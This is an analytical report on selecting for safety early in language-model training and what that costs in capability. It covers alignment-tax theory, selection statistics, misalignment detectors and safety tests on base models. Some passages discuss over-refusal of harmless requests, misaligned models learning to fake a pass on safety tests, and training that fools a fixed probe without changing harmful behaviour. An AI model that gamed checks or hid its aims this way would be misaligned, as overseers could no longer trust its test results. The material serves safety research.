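# Selecting for Safety Early in AI Training: What It Costs the Final Model

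## What early selection for safety means and what it could cost

Early selection for safety is any choice a developer makes, before a language model finishes training, to make the final model safer. The developer can remove harmful text from the training data, add text that shows good conduct, or train several models partway and continue only with those that do well on safety tests. Most safety training comes late, when developers turn a trained model into an assistant. The drawback considered here is that doing some of that work earlier may make the finished model less capable than it could have been.

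Suppose a developer has half-trained four models that share a design and training text and differ only in chance details. One complies with 10% of a set of harmful requests. Another complies with 20% but scores three points higher on a test of mathematics and general knowledge. The developer can finish only one. Choosing the safer model gives up three points now, but nobody will use a half-trained model, so the gap matters only if it remains when training is over.

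### The stages of training

Pretraining is the first and longest stage. The model processes trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and learns to predict the next one. The resulting base model can continue a text but does not reliably answer questions or decline requests. Mid-training is a shorter stage of the same kind of prediction on selected text. The term has no standard definition (*Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, 2025), but the text usually leans towards code, mathematics and worked instructions, with some general text mixed in. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. It normally includes supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers; preference training, in which it learns which of two answers is better; and reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers.

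Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model in the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3 family took about 56 days to go from the start of training to evaluation. Pretraining, mid-training and a short stage on long documents took about 47 of those days, and post-training took about nine.

A run is one complete training of a model. Its seed is a number that fixes the random choices in the run, such as the order in which the data arrive. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, at one point in the run. The Allen Institute published all of Olmo 3's intermediate checkpoints, so outsiders can test the model at many stages of training.

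A model's benchmark scores can rise a lot late in training. *How2Everything* (2026) gives scores on a benchmark of how-to instructions for checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B, a smaller predecessor. The model scored 8.4 when it was 60 per cent of the way through pretraining, 10.4 at the end of pretraining, 22.3 after mid-training and 27.4 after post-training. A developer comparing half-trained models on this benchmark would be comparing them at less than a third of their final scores. Scores on other benchmarks may rise sooner, but the problem is general. Ettinger and colleagues built a separate, easier suite of tests for small models because weak models often score no better than chance on the ordinary ones.

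### Three forms of early selection

A developer who selects through data chooses what the model trains on and when. For example, they might filter out documents about weapons or add stories in which an AI system behaves well.

A developer can also choose among runs or checkpoints, as developers already do routinely, though usually based on capability. Ettinger and colleagues ran Olmo 3's 32B mid-training twice in parallel, then merged and evaluated the results to choose final checkpoints. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) compared one late checkpoint with various averages of several, and kept the single one partly because it scored 77.39 on English accuracy against 77.28 for the best uniform average. Developers could easily add safety scores to such comparisons, and the scores would sometimes favor a different checkpoint. *Evaluation and Restoration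 of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) followed the 7B Olmo 3 models through post-training. The Instruct version gave unsafe answers to 3.0% of the requests in SORRY-Bench, a collection of harmful prompts, after supervised fine-tuning and 3.9% after reinforcement learning. On a second collection, AILuminate, the rate rose from 4.8% to 9.8%. Stopping at the earlier checkpoint would have given a developer the safer model, but without whatever the later stages added.

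Picking one run also rules out averaging several. The OLMo 2 developers trained on the same text in three different orders and averaged the resulting weights. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that the average equalled or beat the best single checkpoint on all six data mixes they tried. A developer who keeps only the safest run could lose that gain even if the run is as capable as the others.

The remaining form is a test that a run must pass to continue. The developer sets a threshold rather than ranking the candidates, and abandons or restarts a run that falls short.

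Developers can select training data, which changes what a model learns, or they can choose among training runs or stop those that fail a test, which only determines which model they keep. The difference affects how far they can trust the test afterwards. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for safety researchers, argues that a model trained to pass a safety test may learn to pass it without becoming safe, whereas discarding models that fail leaves the test as informative as before. A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, disputes that discarding is always better, because developers can discard only a few runs, and training that favours good values early may raise the share of good models by more than it damages the test. The reply also supports screening early, because a weak model is less able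 to fake a pass than a finished one.

If developers repeatedly use the scores from failed runs to design the next run, the test begins to shape the models as well as sort them.

### Four costs, and what to compare

The cost of making an AI system safe is usually called the alignment tax, or safety tax. Alignment Forum's *Alignment Tax* entry defines it as the extra cost of ensuring that a system is aligned (that it does what people intend), compared with building an unaligned one. This includes developer time, computing power and lost performance. Researchers often use the term more narrowly. Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, observes that they use it informally to mean "some capability was lost" and measure it as the difference in benchmark scores before and after alignment. Jan Leike (2022), in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, written when he led safety work at OpenAI,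 separated taxes on performance, development and time to deployment, and counted refusing legitimate requests as part of the performance tax. For early selection, it is better to count refusals separately, which gives four costs.

**Lower benchmark scores** are a loss of capability itself. A developer can attribute them to a safety choice only by comparing the model with one that is identical except for that choice. Otherwise the difference could come from other factors, such as the amount of data, the design or the team's skill. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), which studies a different question, is an example of how closely two models can be matched. It restarted OLMo 2 1B from the released checkpoint at the end of pretraining and repeated the official mid-training with the same recipe and data order, swapping in only a planned set of documents and checking that the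 rest of the data matched. It also used an official run with another seed as a further reference. Such a reference is valuable because if two seeds differ by a point, a half-point drop after safety filtering can't be distinguished from seed variation.

Such a twin is a suitable comparison when developers are choosing data. When they are choosing between runs, a fair comparison gives the safer and the stronger candidate the same remaining training and tests both at the end. When they are choosing between checkpoints, the safer one may score lower only because it was saved earlier in training, in which case the developer could still supply the missing training.

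Benchmark points are also hard to convert into money. Leike proposed measuring the tax as the extra computing the safer model needs, when in use, to match the old score. If it has to produce two answers every time and keep the better one, the tax is 100%.

**Over-refusal** is the refusal of harmless requests. *aiXamine* (2025) gives the example "how to kill a Python process", which asks how to stop a computer program. The test gives the same two models harmless requests that look dangerous and counts the refusals. It needs to be separate from the capability tests, because those give a zero both when a model refuses a chemistry question and when it has lost the knowledge needed to answer it.

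Over-refusal should be measured alongside the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model complies with. A lower rate indicates a safer model, but the rate depends heavily on what counts as complying. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) counts an answer as a refusal if it contains a phrase from a fixed list, such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry", and as a successful attack otherwise. This rule counts a half-trained model's gibberish reply to a dangerous request as a successful attack. It also gives a perfect score to a model that refuses every request, including harmless ones.

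Surveys disagree on whether safer models refuse more harmless requests. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 openly available models and found almost no correlation between over-refusal and harmful compliance (r = -0.032). On OR-Bench, a set of borderline requests, Llama 3 8B refused 11.12% of the harmless prompts and gave unsafe answers to 0.30% of the harmful ones. Qwen 2.5 7B did better on both, at 0.80% and 0.16%. Airavata 7B refused 40.70% of the harmless prompts and still gave unsafe answers to 11.70% of the harmful ones. By contrast, *SSP-Bench* (2026) reports a strong correlation (0.836) between safety scores and over-refusal.

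Scoring may be part of the explanation. Al Hasan and Biswas count a harmless answer to a harmful prompt as safe, while the SSP-Bench result seems to depend more on whether models refuse. If so, a habit of refusing would raise both SSP-Bench numbers. These comparisons are also between models from different companies with different training recipes, so they don't show how stricter selection would change a single model. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) comes closer to showing this because it compares models before and after safety training. After training with R2D, an existing method, models refused harmful requests at a high rate but often refused many more harmless ones than before.

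**Extra compute.** This is measured by comparing total compute, including abandoned runs and safety tests. The developer with four half-trained models has used the compute of two full runs and needs another half to finish one model, for a total of two and a half times the compute of a single run. The finished model need not be weaker than one from a single run, but it may well be weaker than a single model trained with the whole budget. Both comparisons are legitimate, but only the second reflects the capability lost by using compute on abandoned runs.

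**Delay** is measured in calendar time from the start of training to release. Leike recalled that OpenAI took about nine months to get from GPT-3 to an aligned model, and that by late 2022 it could do the same in three. A developer with spare machines can train candidates in parallel and lose little time, but on a fixed cluster, extra runs add days. Olmo 3's two parallel mid-training runs each used half of the 1,024 processors, so a single run on all of them would have finished in roughly half the time.

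### Two expectations

Many people expect making a model safer to reduce its capability. A model that has never seen a subject will know less about it, and a developer who selects training runs for both safety and capability will sometimes have to reject the best run on one of them. Young describes this loss of capability, or "tax", geometrically, as depending on how much safety and capability overlap in a model's internal representations. The Alignment Forum entry places real cases somewhere between "no tax" and "max tax", the extreme at which a safe system would be useless.

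*The case for a negative alignment tax*, a September 2024 post, argues that the tax can fall below zero. Its main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people rate highly. RLHF made models less toxic and so much more useful that every leading company adopted it, including those with little interest in safety for its own sake. The post notes that GPT-4 is both better aligned and more useful than its base model. It also quotes a 2022 paper in which Anthropic reported that alignment training improved its large models but made those below about 10 billion parameters less capable. If some safety techniques also make models more useful, competition would lead companies to adopt them.

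One commenter on the post objected that safety training can at best leave a model's usefulness unchanged. Raters reward helpfulness and harmlessness together, the commenter argued, and rewarding helpfulness alone would probably make the model no less useful and perhaps more so, since users already complain about refusals. The post's writers replied that RLHF changes far more than refusals, and that some techniques inherently improve both safety and capability. Another commenter thought "alignment" and "capability" overlap too much for the post's claim to mean much, because a model that ignores instructions is neither useful nor aligned. *Alignment and capabilities*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises the same concern. Its example is a chess program that wins more often, which is both more capable and closer to what its programmer intended. A third commenter argued that safety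 work could make models more useful on average even if a safe system remained harder to build than a dangerous one.

The first objection seems right about measurement. GPT-4 differs from its base model by a whole stage of training, much of it aimed at usefulness, so comparing the two cannot isolate the effect of the safety training. The proper baseline is a model that had the same training for helpfulness and none for harmlessness. But the objection does not show that the tax is always positive. That probably depends on the safety property, meaning the trait a developer measures. A model that lacks hazardous knowledge is less capable by definition, even if the gap is welcome, whereas a model may learn to choose aligned actions in test scenarios without losing any knowledge.

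RLHF is an imperfect guide for the developer choosing among four half-trained models, because it changes a model and can make it better at two things at once. Picking the safest model doesn't improve any of them, so the effect on capability depends on whether the safer runs tend to finish stronger or weaker than the others.

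## Theory: when choosing for safety should lower capability

A developer who knows how strongly early safety correlates with final capability across training runs can use simple statistics to estimate how capable the run that is safest early on will end up.

### The safest of N candidates

Suppose a developer trains N candidates partway, tests them all for safety and finishes only the safest. Measuring scores in standard deviations from the average puts different tests on one scale. A standard deviation is the typical distance of a run from the average. Suppose also that early safety and final capability are jointly normal, meaning that each follows a bell curve and the expected value of one changes linearly with the other. The slope of that line is their correlation, r, which lies between −1 and 1. A candidate two standard deviations safer than average will then finish, on average, with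 capability 2r standard deviations from the average, above it if r is positive and below it if r is negative.

The highest of several random scores tends to be well above average. Its expected value, written E[max of N], is 1.03 standard deviations for four candidates, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. Taking the safest candidate rather than one at random therefore changes expected final capability by

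r × E[max of N].

With ten candidates and r = −0.2, choosing the safest lowers expected final capability by 0.31 standard deviations relative to the average candidate. With r = +0.2 it raises capability by the same amount, and with r = 0 it has no direct effect. The loss grows slowly with the number of candidates. Testing a hundred instead of ten takes ten times the early training but raises the expected loss at r = −0.2 only from 0.31 to 0.50.

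The size in benchmark points of a 0.31 standard deviation loss depends on how widely the candidates' final scores would vary. If the candidates differ only in their seeds and their final scores have a standard deviation of one point, the loss is about 0.3 points. If they follow different recipes and the standard deviation is five points, the loss is about 1.5 points.

Choosing on safety also means giving up the chance to pick the most capable of the same ten half-trained models, and this loss can be larger. If the early-to-final correlation for capability is 0.6, picking the most capable model gains 0.6 × 1.54 = 0.92 standard deviations. So at r = 0, choosing on safety alone gives the same expected capability as training a single run, but 0.92 standard deviations less than choosing on capability. At r = −0.2 the gap is 1.23. The fair comparison depends on what the developer would otherwise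 have done. A developer who would never have trained ten candidates has spent extra compute on safety but has given up no capability at r = 0.

Developers can avoid most of this loss in capability by using both scores. Suppose the five safest of the ten candidates pass a threshold and the developer finishes training the strongest of those five. The best of five is expected to be 1.16 standard deviations above average in early capability, which falls to 0.70 by the end of training, so the developer gives up only about 0.23. The developer could instead add the two scores with equal weight and choose the candidate with the highest total. The table compares these rules for ten candidates when early safety is unrelated to both early and final capability.

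| Rule | Early safety of the chosen model | Expected final capability | Capability forgone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick at random | 0 | 0 | 0.92 |
| Pick the safest | 1.54 | 0 | 0.92 |
| Pick the strongest of the five safest | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| Pick the highest equal-weight total | 1.09 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Pick the strongest | 0 | 0.92 | 0 |

The equal-weight rule looks better than the threshold here because it gives a lot more safety for very little loss of capability. A threshold still makes sense for a developer who needs every released model to meet a minimum standard, since a model can have a high total despite a poor safety score.

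The same arithmetic applies to a gap between unfinished models. In the earlier example of four half-trained models, the safest scored three points below another on mathematics and general knowledge. If scores are equally spread out halfway and at the end, and the early-to-final correlation is 0.6, the expected gap at the end is 1.8 points, because part of the early gap was luck or a difference in pace. Similarly, if early safety is related to final capability only through early capability, r is the correlation between early safety and early capability multiplied by the early-to-final correlation. If the first is −0.33 and the second is 0.6, r is about −0.2.

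Early safety scores predict final safety just as imperfectly. If the correlation between the two is 0.3, picking the safest of ten gains 1.54 standard deviations of safety when tested but only 0.46 by the end of training. If the correlation is zero, the developer gains no final safety and still gives up the 0.92 of capability. Both correlations have to be measured on real runs, and they probably differ a lot from one safety property to another.

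The bell curve is a convenient assumption and could be wrong in either direction. Some runs go wrong during training and produce models that are poor at everything. Discarding them improves both safety and capability, which is a reason to expect a positive r in a pool with many bad runs. But a half-trained model can score as the safest because it refuses everything or can't write a coherent answer to a dangerous request. The relationship between safety and capability would then stop being linear at the very top of the safety ranking, where the developer is choosing. Developers can easily guard against this by requiring a minimum capability score before ranking on safety.

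### Discarding models that fail a test

In the discussion so far, safety has been a matter of degree. But some of the worry about advanced AI concerns a yes-or-no property, whether the model is aligned. Developers can't observe this directly and can only test for it. Matt MacDermott's post *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* gives an example in which 90% of a developer's ideas for training an aligned model produce a misaligned one. A test passes 90% of the aligned models and fails 90% of the misaligned ones.

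If the developer trains 100 models, ten are aligned and nine of those pass. Nine of the 90 misaligned models also pass, so half of the 18 passing models are aligned. A developer who discards every model that fails and tries another idea therefore ends up with a 50% chance of an aligned model instead of 10%.

The developer could instead add a penalty during training whenever the model fails the test. MacDermott supposes that a tiny change to the weights of a misaligned model that fails the test would make it pass. Training works by small changes that reduce the penalty, so it would probably find that tiny change and leave the model as misaligned as before. Every model would pass, and about 10% would be aligned. He says that the 50% follows mathematically from his assumptions, while the 10% is a judgement about how training behaves.

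In his analogy, two donors each want to give a million pounds to a French speaker. One stops passers-by and asks them to translate a sentence, and the first person who manages it probably speaks French. The other puts up a poster announcing the sentence and the prize. The first person to see it looks up the translation, so a correct answer is no longer evidence that someone speaks French.

Selection puts less pressure on models than training does because it can only choose among existing ones. When a developer keeps the best of ten models, any kind of model can be at most ten times as common among the winners as among the candidates. If one run in 10,000 would by chance produce a model that fools the test, at most one winner in 1,000 will be such a model. Training has no such limit, because each update builds on the last.

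Selection also does well in a related problem, where the candidates are answers to one prompt. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives the best trade-off any alignment method could achieve, and compares common methods with it on a safety dataset and a summarisation task. Best-of-N sampling, which generates N answers and keeps the one that a scoring model rates highest, came close to the limit. PPO and GRPO, two widely used reinforcement learning algorithms, fell short of it. The result supports the view that selection uses a score efficiently, but the theoretical limit assumes an ideal score, and generating ten answers takes far less compute than training ten models.

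### Testing partway through training

MacDermott places his test at the end of training. This is expensive because only 18% of models pass, so the developer needs about 5.6 full runs for each model accepted. The same arithmetic applies to an earlier test, though this report's figures for that case are invented for illustration.

Suppose a second test is available when a run is 20% complete and is right only 70% of the time, for aligned and misaligned models alike. Out of 1,000 runs, 100 are on course to be aligned and 900 are not. In the first group 70 pass the early test, and in the second 270 do, so 340 runs continue. If the developer finishes and accepts all of them, 21% are aligned. Training uses a fifth of a full run's compute for each of the 1,000 runs and another four fifths for each of the 340. The total equals 472 full runs, or about 1.4 per accepted model.

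Suppose the developer also applies the final test to those 340. If the two tests make their mistakes independently, 63 aligned and 27 misaligned models pass both. The developer has then used the same 472 runs to get 90 accepted models.

| Tests used | Accepted models that are aligned | Full runs per accepted model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 1.0 |
| Early test only | 21% | 1.4 |
| Final test only | 50% | 5.6 |
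| Early and final tests | 70% | 5.2 |

Adding a mediocre early test to a good final one raises the share of accepted models that are aligned. It also slightly reduces the compute needed, because the early test stops bad runs before they have used most of theirs. Used alone, the early test takes little compute, but four in five of the models it accepts are misaligned.

If aligned and misaligned runs are equally capable on average, none of these schemes makes the accepted model less capable, but they use compute that the developer could have put into a single larger model. If misaligned runs tended to finish training one standard deviation more capable, raising the aligned share from 10% to 70% would lower expected capability by 0.6 standard deviations. If misaligned runs tended to finish less capable, the same change would raise expected capability.

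*Did you lie?* (2026) gives some support to the assumption that an early test is less accurate. It compares four lie detectors: a language model that judges the tested model's written reasoning, two probes (small classifiers that read a model's internal activations), and a method based on the probabilities the model gives to its answers. All four were more accurate on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. A half-trained model might therefore be harder to test for honesty than a finished one. This inference is loose because the comparison is between different models, not checkpoints of one training run.

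*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, the reply to MacDermott, suggests the opposite. If weak models are worse at faking a pass, the early test could be the more accurate of the two, at least for misalignment that a model would try to hide. But the early test can detect only misalignment that already exists, so a model that first acquires a bad goal during reinforcement learning would pass an accurate test at 20% of pretraining without faking.

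### When the assumptions fail

The jump from 50% to 70% depends on the two tests making independent mistakes. Suppose instead that every misaligned model able to pass the final test also passes the early one, perhaps because the tests use similar questions, and that every aligned model that would fail the final test also fails the early one. Then 70 aligned and 90 misaligned models pass both tests, so only 44% of the accepted models are aligned, a lower share than with the final test alone. The early test rejects 30 aligned models but none of the misaligned models that can pass the final test. It still reduces the number of runs per accepted model to about three.

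Training ideas may also succeed or fail together. One commenter on MacDermott's post thought alignment is probably either easy, so many ideas work, or hard, so hardly any do. According to the reply to the post, a similar point applies to its own calculations, because the ideas come from one community, often from the same people, and the runs may be nearly identical apart from a few settings.

Suppose it is equally likely that 20% of the ideas work and that none do, so the average is still 10%. A developer who keeps trying until a model passes will eventually get one. If 20% of the ideas work, 69% of passing models are aligned. If none work, the developer keeps discarding models until a misaligned one passes by mistake. The overall chance that the passing model is aligned is therefore 35%, compared with 50% if exactly 10% of the ideas were known to work. Repeated failures lower this chance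 further because they suggest that none of the ideas work. After ten failures in a row, the next model to pass has only about a 9% chance of being aligned.

MacDermott agrees that low base rates are a serious problem. If 1% of models are aligned and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass, discarding failures raises the share to 2%. Even the 90% accurate test would raise it only to about 8%, and would require more than nine runs per accepted model. He is right that several reasonably good tests with independent errors could be as effective as one excellent test, but independence is hard to establish when most tests examine the same few behaviours.

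MacDermott's calculation also assumes that developers draw ideas at random, but in practice they use failed runs to plan later ones. He acknowledges this and replies that machine learning researchers do the same with ordinary validation data, the examples they hold back from training to check a model, and that the resulting overfitting is usually manageable. The analogy is encouraging but inexact, because a standard validation set contains thousands of examples with known answers, while nobody has a reliable list of which past models were aligned. If repeated redesign raised the share of misaligned models that pass from 10% to 30%, a model that passed would have a 25% chance of being aligned, and the developer might not notice the change.

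### Training against the test instead

The reply to MacDermott weighs the damage that training does to a test against any rise in the share of aligned models. It uses Bayes' rule in the form of odds:

odds of alignment after passing = odds before × (pass rate of aligned models ÷ pass rate of misaligned models).

In MacDermott's example, 10% of models are aligned before testing, which is odds of 1 to 9. Passing the test multiplies those odds by nine, so half of the models that pass are aligned. If training on the test from an early stage raised the initial share to 40% but reduced the multiplier to three, the odds after passing would be 2 to 1, or 67%, and the developer would discard fewer models. If training raised the share only to 15% and made the test worthless, the final share would be 15%, compared with 50% from discarding models that fail.

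The disagreement is about whether training on a test makes the model more aligned or only better at passing. The reply argues that MacDermott's premise, the short distance in weight space between failing and passing, is not enough to decide this, because the result also depends on what the rest of the training objective rewards. If ordinary training already strongly favours misaligned models that fail over misaligned models that pass, a small extra reward for passing will change little. Timing could also matter. If a model's values become harder to change as training goes on, rewarding good behaviour early may shape those values, while doing so later would teach a model with settled values to pretend.

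The reply also describes a test that would do harm if used in training. If developers rewarded models for confessing few mistakes, a misaligned model could score perfectly by never admitting anything, while a mostly aligned model with small flaws would confess some and score worse. The reply favors running a good test on models the developer intends to throw away, learning which training ideas produce bad results, and dropping those ideas. This is still early selection, but it chooses among training recipes rather than individual runs, and it brings back the problem of repeated use.

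*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tested part of this dispute by fine-tuning models with a probe as the only safety signal. At each step, the model wrote answers, the probe scored its activations for harmfulness or dishonesty, and training adjusted the model to lower the score. A second term in the training objective kept the model close to the original. Two models started out willing to answer harmful requests: Mistral 7B Instruct, and a version of Llama 3 8B from which an automated tool had removed the tendency to refuse.

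When the probe stayed fixed, MacDermott's prediction held. The probe's penalty fell to zero, but the harmfulness of the answers stayed above 0.40 on a scale from zero to one. Training had moved the activations across the probe's boundary without changing what the model did. When the researchers refitted the probe after each update, using the same labelled examples but the model's new activations, harmfulness fell substantially. In a separate experiment on the reasoning model Qwen3-14B, honesty under pressure rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the probe's design.

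The test also remained informative. Probes trained from scratch on the finished models could still separate harmful from harmless text, with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), compared with 0.88 and 0.89 on the original models. For dishonesty, they scored 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99 before.

Measured capability changed little. Mistral's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 0.56 to 0.53, and the Llama model's rose from 0.61 to 0.62. But the researchers picked the safest checkpoint among those that kept at least 95% of the original score on three benchmarks, so the average loss was small partly because of how they chose. The benchmark scores also didn't reflect a serious defect. The models trained for harmlessness almost never refused outright, and many of their answers to harmful requests were broken text. One replied to a request for bomb-making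 instructions with a recipe for chicken fajitas, taking "bomb" as slang for delicious. Answers in the honesty experiment stayed coherent.

These results are evidence against the claim that training on a detector always fails. They don't show whether it would work on a more capable model that could hide its aims, or over much longer training. They also come from finished models, so they are weak evidence about using a probe during pretraining, when activations change far more between updates.

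A less direct option is to let the detector decide which training examples need careful checking. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) trained models on pairs of truthful and deceptive answers. When their detector, a probe, flagged an answer as a likely lie, a reliable but expensive labeller judged it. A cheap labeller, who tends to prefer a convincing lie to the truth, judged the rest. In their simulation, the labeller chose the lie over the truth about 73% of the time if the probe missed it and 12% if the probe caught it. After training with a probe set to catch 99% of lies, 34% of answers from a model with one billion parameters were deceptive and undetected, compared with 14% from one with 405 billion.

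Their probes were much less useful when the training text came from a different source than the text used to build them. In one test on Qwen models, a probe with its threshold set to catch 90% of lies also flagged more than 30% of truthful answers. In early selection, a detector calibrated on a finished model, or on another developer's model, might likewise reject many sound checkpoints, and each false alarm would waste a partial training run. Hollinsworth and colleagues did not measure how their training affected general capability, so the study provides no estimate of the tax.

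*In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* concedes that the straightforward version of this training, which adds a detector's reading of a language model's internals to the reward, deserves the criticism it gets. It defends work on other versions by analogy with the brain. A person can feel distress just from believing that a distant friend is suffering, so the brain's reward system apparently responds to something inside the person's model of the world. Evolution therefore seems to have found some way to make such a signal work.

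Budget probably matters most when a developer chooses between the two approaches. Discarding failures is safer when the developer can afford many runs and has a test that nobody has trained on. A developer who can afford only one run has nothing to select from and would have to make that run more likely to succeed.

### The geometry of the alignment tax

The selection formula describes a choice among models. It doesn't explain why changing a model for safety, as developers do when they filter data or add safety examples, might make it less capable. Young offers a theory of this, based on the common hypothesis that a language model represents concepts as directions in its internal activations.

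A model's activations at a given layer are a list of numbers, often several thousand, which can be treated as a point in a space with that many dimensions. Young assumes that moving the point in one direction makes the model safer and that moving it in another improves some capability, such as arithmetic. Safety training moves the point a limited distance B, because developers normally penalise a model for drifting far from where it started. The safety gain is the part of this movement along the safety direction, and the capability change is the part along the capability direction.

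The tax rate, τ, measures how far the safety and capability directions overlap. If a unit vector in the safety direction is projected onto the capability direction, τ is the squared length of that projection. With several capabilities, the projection is onto the subspace that their directions span. For a single capability at an angle α to safety, τ is cos²α, which is 0 when the directions are at right angles and 1 when they lie on the same line.

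At 60 degrees the cosine is 0.5, so the tax rate τ is 0.25, meaning that by this measure a quarter of the safety direction overlaps with capability. Young shows that the most safety a developer can add without changing capability is B√(1 − τ), which here is 0.87B, or 87% of the maximum safety gain. The developer achieves this by moving at right angles to the capability direction.

Squaring removes the sign, so the tax rate doesn't show whether the overlap helps or hurts. The rate is 0.25 at both 60 and 120 degrees, but moving straight towards safety raises capability by 0.5B at 60 degrees and lowers it by 0.5B at 120. Only the second case is a tax in the ordinary sense. Under the theory's own definitions, safety and capability rise together at zero degrees, and the hard case, in which every gain in safety lowers capability, is at 180 degrees. Young mistakenly describes zero as the hard case.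 Elsewhere the theory does allow for a "negative tax", where improving a capability also improves safety, but the tax rate alone can't distinguish it from a positive one.

When the directions that improve safety and capability are 120 degrees apart, a model can get 87% of the possible safety gain without losing capability. Getting the remaining 13% lowers capability by half the movement budget. Much of the alignment tax that researchers observe could come from training methods that don't search for the safety gains that leave capability unchanged.

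*Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (2025) describes a reinforcement learning method that restricts safety updates to directions that should leave general capabilities unchanged. In Young's account of the results, safety improved and most benchmarks fell by less than 1%, with larger losses in mathematics and coding. Under the theory, the larger losses would come from greater overlap between safety and those skills. But as Young admits, any theory with an adjustable degree of overlap could fit such findings after the fact. A real test would be to measure the overlap first and then predict which benchmarks will fall.

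Another prediction is that only part of the tax shrinks as models grow. Young divides the tax into a part that comes from the tasks themselves and a part that comes from crowding, which occurs because a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so unrelated ones must overlap slightly. If concepts are packed at random, the crowding part is roughly the number of unrelated capabilities divided by the number of dimensions. For 100 capabilities, that is about 2.4% in a model with 4,096 dimensions and 1.2% in one with 8,192. Trained models don't pack concepts at random, however, so the exact rate is doubtful. The other part would remain at any size. For example, persuasion and manipulation both depend on knowing what a reader believes, and useful chemistry shares much of its content with dangerous chemistry. If this division is right, experiments on small models will overstate the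 tax for some capabilities and estimate it correctly for others.

The geometry closely resembles the arithmetic of selection. The cosine of the angle corresponds to the correlation, and the distance B corresponds to E[max of N]. The free part also has an equivalent in selection. If early safety and early capability have a correlation of −0.33, a developer can rank candidates on the part of the safety score that capability doesn't predict, which keeps 94% of the early safety gain with no expected loss of early capability. However, an angle describes the inside of one model, while a correlation describes how the runs in a group differ, so a model with a favourable angle could belong to a group with an unfavourable correlation.

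Several of Young's assumptions limit the theory even for finished models. Young treats safety and capability as linear and analyses one layer at a time. The theory also describes only average behaviour, so it does not cover attackers who search for a model's worst response. Finally, Young takes the safety direction as given. If that direction tracks refusal rather than harmlessness, a developer could move a model far along it without losing capability and still have an unsafe model.

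The theory's biggest limitation for early selection is that it doesn't describe how a model changes during training. It describes small movements around a model whose capabilities have already settled. In a half-trained model, the relevant directions are still forming and may rotate as the model learns. If a developer removes chemistry text before the model has learned any chemistry, there is no chemistry direction yet to move along or avoid, and the removal affects which directions develop later. A developer could measure the angle at successive checkpoints to see whether it settles early. Until it settles, a low tax rate halfway through training is weak evidence that the tax will be low at the end.

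Later training can also undo the safety gained from an early choice. In *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) study models that become less safe when developers fine-tune them to be better at a task. They analyse two methods meant to limit this loss of safety, and relate the trade-off to how similar the training datasets are, how much their contexts overlap and how the alignment loss changes around the aligned model. Their theory starts from a model that is already aligned, so it too leaves out pretraining. But if it applies to the final stages of training, the value of choosing a safer base model depends partly on data that the developer may not have chosen yet.

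## Measurements: which safety properties show in unfinished models

To select for safety early, a developer has to measure it in an unfinished model. Safety in such a model can refer to whether the model represents the difference between harmful and harmless text, how likely it is to write harmful text when it continues a passage, or how safely it behaves once post-training has made it an assistant. Developers care mostly about the last of these, but partway through pretraining they can observe only the first two.

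### Testing a model that isn't an assistant yet

Safety tests for assistants consist of harmful requests, and a base model hasn't learned to answer requests. If a developer gives it a question about picking locks, it may continue with more questions, as a quiz would, or with a reply from an imaginary forum user. A scorer can mark the result safe or unsafe, but the mark is weak evidence of how the future assistant will behave.

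Post-training also changes the scores a lot. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* reports that the Olmo 3 7B base model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of SORRY-Bench requests. The rate was 3.9% for the finished Instruct model and 7.6% for the finished Think model, which reasons in writing before it answers.

Refusal barely exists before post-training. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) used 60 harmful prompts to search several OLMo checkpoints for an activation direction that controls refusal. The base model seldom refused, and removing the candidate direction hardly changed that. All four post-trained checkpoints refused nearly every prompt, and removing the direction made them refuse less, though the effect was smaller after supervised fine-tuning than at later stages. A developer who ranked half-trained models by refusal rate would therefore be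 measuring a behavior the models have not yet learned.

One substitute is a completion test, which gives the model the opening of a harmful text and checks whether the model continues it. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) introduced a set of these tests for base models. The attack success rate was 44% for an ordinary base model and 11% for a model whose pretraining included safety measures, so the tests can distinguish between base models. They measure disposition, but an incoherent model may again look safe, and a model that continues a villain's speech in character may still become a well-behaved assistant.

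Developers can also give every candidate the same short fine-tuning and then use the ordinary assistant tests. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) tests its models as base models, after standard instruction tuning that includes some refusals, and after harmless fine-tuning on mathematics. The last test can show whether ordinary training weakens a model's safety. Testing after fine-tuning comes closest to measuring the behaviour that matters, but if the short fine-tuning teaches refusal, it may make all the candidates look alike.

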